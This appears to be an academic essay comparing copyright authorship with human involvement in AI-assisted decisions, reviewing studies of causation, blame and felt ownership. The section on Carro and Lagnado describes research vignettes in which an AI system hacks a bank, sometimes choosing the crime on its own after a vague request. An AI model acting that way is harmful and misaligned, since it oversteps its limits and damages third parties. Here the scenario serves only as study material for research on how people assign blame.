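Copyright protects expression, not ideas, and the content of a decision is closer to an idea. Suppose the officer studies an application, rejects it because the budget doesn't add up, and asks the AI to write the letter. She would have no copyright in the letter if her only contribution was that instruction, but she clearly made the decision. Now suppose the AI chooses the result and the grounds, and she rewrites its letter in her own words without checking the application. She may have copyright in the new wording, although she contributed very little to the decision. Colorado's Act suits decisions better, because it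 excludes tools that people use solely to draft or summarise information for human review.

Wording matters more in some decisions than in others. A carefully chosen phrase in a court's judgment may bind later courts, and the conditions of a grant are part of what the office decides. Even then, people affected by the decision care about what the words require of them. Copyright law treats two differently worded grant conditions as separate expressions even if they require the same thing of the student who has to comply.

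Copyright can also protect a work in parts. The US Copyright Office can register a book's text and leave out its AI-made pictures, but a grants office can't reject a student only to the extent that a human wrote the reasons, because she either gets the money or doesn't. Some decisions do have separable parts, such as the amount of a grant and the date for a progress report, and an officer might decide one and leave the other to the AI. But the result usually still depends on several parts together. If the AI's track-record score was enough to get an application rejected, human judgment about the application's originality can't make the rejection partly valid.

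The two tests also treat agreement with the AI differently. A person who carefully reviews an AI-made picture and accepts it unchanged adds no expression, so under the US test she gets no copyright in it. An officer who carefully reviews a student's application and accepts the AI's recommendation can fully satisfy California's test. This difference is reasonable because accepting a picture puts none of the person's choices into its lines and colours, whereas deciding that a student deserves the money is a judgment about that student, even if the AI reached the same conclusion first.

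Originality is a poor requirement for decisions. Copyright rewards creative choices and ignores effort, but good officials applying clear rules should often reach the same answer, and applicants want them to be diligent and fair. An originality requirement would favour officials who decided similar cases differently from their colleagues.

Much of this follows from the different purposes of the laws. Copyright allocates rights in a work, so if nobody contributed enough to a picture to be its author, everyone can be free to use it. Decision law protects the people affected, and a student who is refused tuition money is no better off if nobody counts as the author of the refusal. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity and says it aims to keep people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. To that end, the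 laws place duties on the organisation, which must answer the student whether or not any of its employees qualifies as an author.

Setting the copyright minimum too high may deny an artist a copyright she earned, while setting the minimum for human review of decisions too low lets an office avoid its duties by adding a signature, harming the applicant. A legislator could therefore reasonably require more human involvement in a decision, or a different kind, than a court requires for copyright in a picture.

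A test of human involvement in a decision can borrow some features of the US copyright test. It can depend on whether a person did certain necessary things rather than on her total share, and it can give no credit for changes she made at random.

The duty to disclose the AI's part also carries over from copyright to decisions. Copyright applicants have a reason to understate that part, because a broader claim is worth more. An office has a reason to overstate its human review, because this can exempt it from the rules. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a notice after an unfavourable decision to describe the role of the system and of any human reviewer. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score had the same weight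 as interviewers' scores.

The grants officer's office could tell a rejected student that an AI system supplied three of the five criteria and all the scores, and that an official wrote the other two criteria and could have reversed the recommendation. It could add that the officer had considered the student's application only if it had a record that she opened the file.

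## How people judge who made a decision

A student who learns that an AI system supplied all the scores behind her rejection will form a view about who rejected her. If ordinary judgments fit the scalar view, people's willingness to say that an official made a decision will rise smoothly with the official's contribution, whereas if they fit the threshold view, it will jump at some minimum contribution.

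Psychologists have asked people whether someone *caused* an outcome, how much *credit or blame* someone deserves, and whether they feel that a piece of work belongs to them (*psychological ownership*). They have seldom asked directly who made a decision. People can answer these questions differently, so the first three give only indirect evidence of who people think made a decision.

### Partial causes and unsure people

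Philosophers disagree about whether one thing can be more of a cause than another, but ordinary people are selective about what they call a cause. As *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* notes, they readily say that lightning caused a forest fire but hesitate to say the same about the oxygen in the air, which the fire also needed.

Average ratings on a scale often fall somewhere in the middle, but they can hide what each person thinks. Suppose five people each set a different minimum share of the work that the grants officer must do to count as the author: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. Each rates her authorship at 0 below that minimum and 100 above it. Their average rating is 20 when she does 20 percent of the work, 40 when she does 40 percent, and so on. The averages rise in a straight line, although none of the five thinks that authorship comes in degrees.

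In *Are causal judgments graded?*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues looked at individual ratings from four earlier studies of causation and found that they clustered at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Rounding every answer to one of three levels preserved 92 to 95 percent of the variation, only somewhat more than the roughly 85 to 90 percent that rounding would preserve if the answers were evenly spread. They concluded that individuals change their ratings in jumps, and that smooth trends appear only when researchers average over many people.

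The middle cluster is hard to interpret because someone who answers 50 out of 100 may think that a factor was a partial cause, or may be unsure whether it was a cause at all. O'Neill and colleagues tested both explanations in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022). In one experiment, confident people tended to give all-or-nothing answers, while unsure people gave more answers in between. In a second experiment, ratings also depended on how normal a factor was and how many other possible causes there were, and differences in confidence didn't account for these effects. So some people who give middling answers seem to think the factor was a weak cause, while others seem unsure whether it was a cause.

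The same ambiguity would affect ratings of authorship. Someone who thinks authorship requires a minimum contribution, but isn't sure where that minimum lies, might give the officer 50 when her contribution is close to it. Someone who thinks she is half an author would give the same answer.

### Swapping the human and the AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with nearly 700 people from the UK and the US. Participants read about an AI system that hacked a bank after talking to a user named Henry Brown. They then rated how much Brown and the AI had each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

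One study, with about 160 people, varied how much Brown left to the AI. Some participants read that he had told it to hack the bank, others that he had only asked it to "generate money quickly", and others that he had only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign. In another study, with 160 new participants, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

| What happened | Brown as cause | AI as cause | Blame for Brown | Blame for AI |
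|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions his plans and the AI chooses both goal and method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hack and Brown carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

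When only one party chose to hack, participants rated that party as the greater cause. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants rated Brown higher in either role. They also gave Brown higher causal ratings than the AI for the same act, with 93 versus 80 for choosing to hack and 51 versus 27 for making the vague request.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous than humans. A person ordered to rob a bank can refuse, whereas an AI given the same order may seem to have little choice. If participants thought this, the difference isn't simply a bias against people. But the studies didn't measure how much control participants thought each party had, so this explanation remains a guess.

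The ratings don't simply follow counterfactual dependence either. When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, even though they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI.

Brown's causal ratings fall by 31 points when he stops specifying the hack, and then by only three when he stops asking for anything at all. This could reflect a minimum level of contribution, but participants may also have been responding to his intentions, since he wants a crime only in the first case. The average is still 48 when he merely mentions his plans, which is surprisingly high for someone who did so little. Individual answers varied widely, so that average may combine many low ratings with many high ones.

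In the remaining studies, Brown's rating fell when the story included more parties. When he asked for money and the AI chose to hack, his causal rating was 51. It was 38 in a version that added a developer who had neglected safety testing, even though Brown also left the AI unsupervised in that version while he went shopping. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and his rating was 25.

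Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they did not have to take points away from Brown. They seem to have partly treated causation as a fixed amount to be divided among the parties. That is a reason to be careful with such ratings, since Brown made the same request whether the story described one AI system or two components. The grants officer might likewise seem less of an author if a letter to applicants listed the scoring model and the drafting tool separately.

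In the *Plural Causes* experiments, participants rated single causes and pairs of causes. Theories in which people evaluate a pair as a whole predicted the ratings better than a theory in which they score each cause separately and then combine the scores.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI system

Brown's readers knew exactly what he and the AI had each done. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) didn't tell participants which member of a team was at fault. Over four studies, they asked 1,801 people about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Some teams consisted of two people, and others of a person and an AI system.

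Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible one human team member was. They rated that person 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI system than when it was another human. The pattern held even when participants imagined being the team member. In one study, they gave themselves an average of 56 with an AI partner and 45 with a human one. The pattern also held for both a serious mistake, falsifying clients' finances, and a minor filing error.

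Autonomy again explains part of the effect, a little under half in the study that measured it. Participants in that study thought the person had more autonomy than the AI. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had didn't explain the effect.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because most of the sliders divided responsibility between the two partners, so every point the person gained was a point the AI lost. Participants may have meant only that an AI is less responsible than a colleague would be, not that the person was more responsible. The smallest effect, 7 points, came from the study whose slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible".

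These results seem to conflict with those of Carro and Lagnado, whose participants often rated the AI as the greater cause and blamed it more. The most likely reason is that their stories said the AI had chosen to commit the crime. Without that information, people seem to treat the human as the one who had the real choice. Carro and Lagnado also describe earlier research as mixed. In studies of self-driving cars, people blamed the system more than the human, but in an agricultural example they blamed a robot less than a person who made the same decision.

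The grants officer is in a similar position for the 94 decisions where she agreed with the AI, and people who see her signature may hold her responsible for any mistakes. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees who work with AI could get more than their fair share of blame. Their studies varied who the partner was, not how much anyone contributed, so they can't show how little she would have to do to avoid that blame.

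### Credit for the same help

The authorship people declare doesn't always match what they feel. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used the language model GPT-3 to write postcards. Participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-written text, but they often didn't name the AI as an author either. Having more influence over the text strengthened their sense of ownership, whereas personalising the AI's writing made no difference to this mismatch, the ghostwriter effect.

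People who left out the AI didn't always do so on principle. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, note that 61.5 percent of participants in the larger postcard study thought people should have to disclose an AI's part. The name someone puts on a document can therefore be poor evidence of who they believe wrote it.

People also give AI systems less credit than humans for the same help. *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 602 people. Respondents thought help took as much authorship away from a writer whether it came from a person or an AI system, but they gave a human helper more authorship and responsibility than an AI that gave the same level of support.

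If the writer loses as much authorship to an AI as to a human, but the AI gains less than the human would, some of the authorship goes to nobody. A slider that divides 100 points between two partners can't record the missing share, which is a good reason to rate each partner separately.

He and colleagues surveyed 155 office professionals, asking them to imagine writing something at work with either a colleague or an AI system. The scenarios varied in how much the partner contributed, who took the initiative, and the type of contribution, such as content or only recommendations. All three affected how much credit participants gave, and they consistently gave the AI less credit than the colleague for equivalent contributions. Some also considered the quality of the partner's contribution.

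*Who Shaped What?* (2026) reviews this and similar research and concludes that people don't judge creative contribution by the amount of activity alone. An experiment that varied only the amount might therefore find a minimum amount for one kind of work, such as proposing ideas, that doesn't apply to another, such as correcting grammar.

### Longer prompts and felt ownership

The most gradual changes in contribution come from experiments on felt ownership. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, had 31 people produce short stories of 150 to 200 words. Each person wrote one story alone and used prompts of three different lengths to get the others from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. A second experiment, with 34 new people, tried even longer prompts. Participants rated their ownership of each story from 1 to 7:

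| What the person wrote | Ownership, first experiment | Ownership, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 | Not tested |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | Not tested |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | Not tested | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | Not tested | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Felt ownership rose quickly at first as prompts got longer, then levelled off. Even people who wrote a prompt longer than the story felt less ownership than people who wrote the story themselves. The amount of writing can't explain that gap. In the first experiment, people typed an average of 160 words for the longest prompt and 171 for their own story, yet ownership was 1.7 points higher for the story. People who wrote the story chose its final wording, so felt ownership seems to depend partly on control over the features of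 the text.

The ratings don't show whether ownership requires a minimum prompt length. Average ownership more than doubled between the 3-word prompt and the next length, which averaged 67 words, but nobody tested anything in between. Ownership might have risen gradually, or jumped at some point such as 10 or 40 words.

In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) then tried to get people to write more without forcing them to. Anyone who wrote a short prompt had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Compared with using an ordinary chat window, the 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the stories.

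Some of that feeling of ownership may have come from effort, although moving a slider adds nothing to a story. Practice may also have helped, because everyone used the ordinary window first. In a second experiment, with 30 people, the AI suggested ways to expand the prompts. The prompts became longer still, but the feeling of ownership didn't increase further. Perhaps people don't feel that an idea the AI proposed is theirs, though an experiment this small could easily miss a modest increase.

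People's sense of ownership is also a poor guide to what they contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember what they made with AI and what they made without it. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, people's sense of their contribution depended most on how good they thought the automated aid was.

People may not notice some of what an AI contributes. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) proposes tracing who introduced and changed the goals of a conversation, instead of only who wrote the final text. *When No One Owns the Judgment* describes findings from this kind of research suggesting that AI has limited influence on the overall direction of the work but more on smaller decisions that users don't always recognise. The grants officer might sincerely say that she made every decision and be wrong about many of the smaller ones.

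### An experiment that could find a minimum

None of these experiments varied contribution finely enough to detect a minimum. Carro and Lagnado compared three levels of human involvement, which differed in kind as well as amount. Joshi and Vogel tested five prompt lengths across two experiments, but left a wide gap near the bottom of the range, where a low minimum would be.

A better experiment could use a grant decision that depends on 20 questions, such as whether the budget is realistic and whether the project would benefit the public. The officer would settle anywhere from none to all 20 of them, and the AI would settle the rest. The result, the officer's signature and the quality of the reasoning would stay the same. Each participant would see many versions in random order and answer three questions about each:

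1. Did the officer make this decision?
2. How much of the decision was hers, from 0 to 100?
3. How confident are you in these answers?

The yes-or-no question alone can't show whether someone applies a minimum, because anyone who says no at 0 and yes at 20 has to switch somewhere. The ratings show what happens on either side of the switch. On the scalar view, they should rise throughout the range. On the threshold view, they should stay low, jump and then stay high. On the threshold-then-share view, they should stay at 0 up to the minimum and then rise. Researchers would have to examine each person's answers separately, because averaging would blur jumps that happen in different places.

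The questions aren't equally important, so researchers should also vary which ones the officer settles. Otherwise everyone's judgment might change sharply at the seventh question only because that question is about whether the project is any good. They could also change the size of the grant, to test whether people expect more of the officer when more money is at stake, or specify whether she read the AI's answers.

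People who see many versions of one story will soon notice what is changing, and may make up a rule to be consistent. Each person in a second group should therefore see only one version. Their answers couldn't show whether an individual's judgment jumps between versions, but a large difference between the two groups' averages would suggest that seeing many versions had changed people's judgments.

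### How much weight these judgments can carry

If nearly everyone's ratings jumped when the officer settled six of the 20 questions, this would show that people apply the word "author" as if there were a minimum contribution. But they might do so because schools, journals or employers had taught them a rule, just as people agree on which exam marks count as a pass because examiners chose the line. Ratings that rose smoothly would not refute the threshold view either, even if everyone felt confident, because people might be rating the contribution rather than the status that depends on it.

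Ratings also change with things that have nothing to do with authorship. Describing the AI as two components halved Brown's causal rating. The scale can matter too. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, people gave something that had no effect on the outcome higher average ratings on a scale that started at zero than on one that also allowed negative answers. A minimum of "30 out of 100" might therefore change if researchers redesigned the scale.

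Even so, ordinary judgments deserve some weight, because authorship is partly a status that people give one another. A theory that counted the technician who restarts the server as the main author of every grant decision would not fit what the word means. Judgments are better evidence when most people share them and still hold them after the question is reworded and they have had time to reflect. The idea that choosing what to do matters more than merely being needed might meet those conditions, but an average rating of 51 probably wouldn't.

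People's judgments about who made a decision carry less weight when people agree about what happened but disagree about what should follow. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that even a complete record of contributions can't determine whether someone should lose professional credit or who is responsible for harm, since that depends on the obligations and norms of the setting. A survey could show what most people think those norms are, but a norm can be unfair even if most people accept it. If most people blamed a grants officer for a mistake in a file her employer gave her no time to read, they might be blaming the wrong party.

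An employer should take that reaction into account even if it is unfair. If an officer's name will go on 100 letters, the employer can give her time to read the files first, or tell applicants which files she didn't read.
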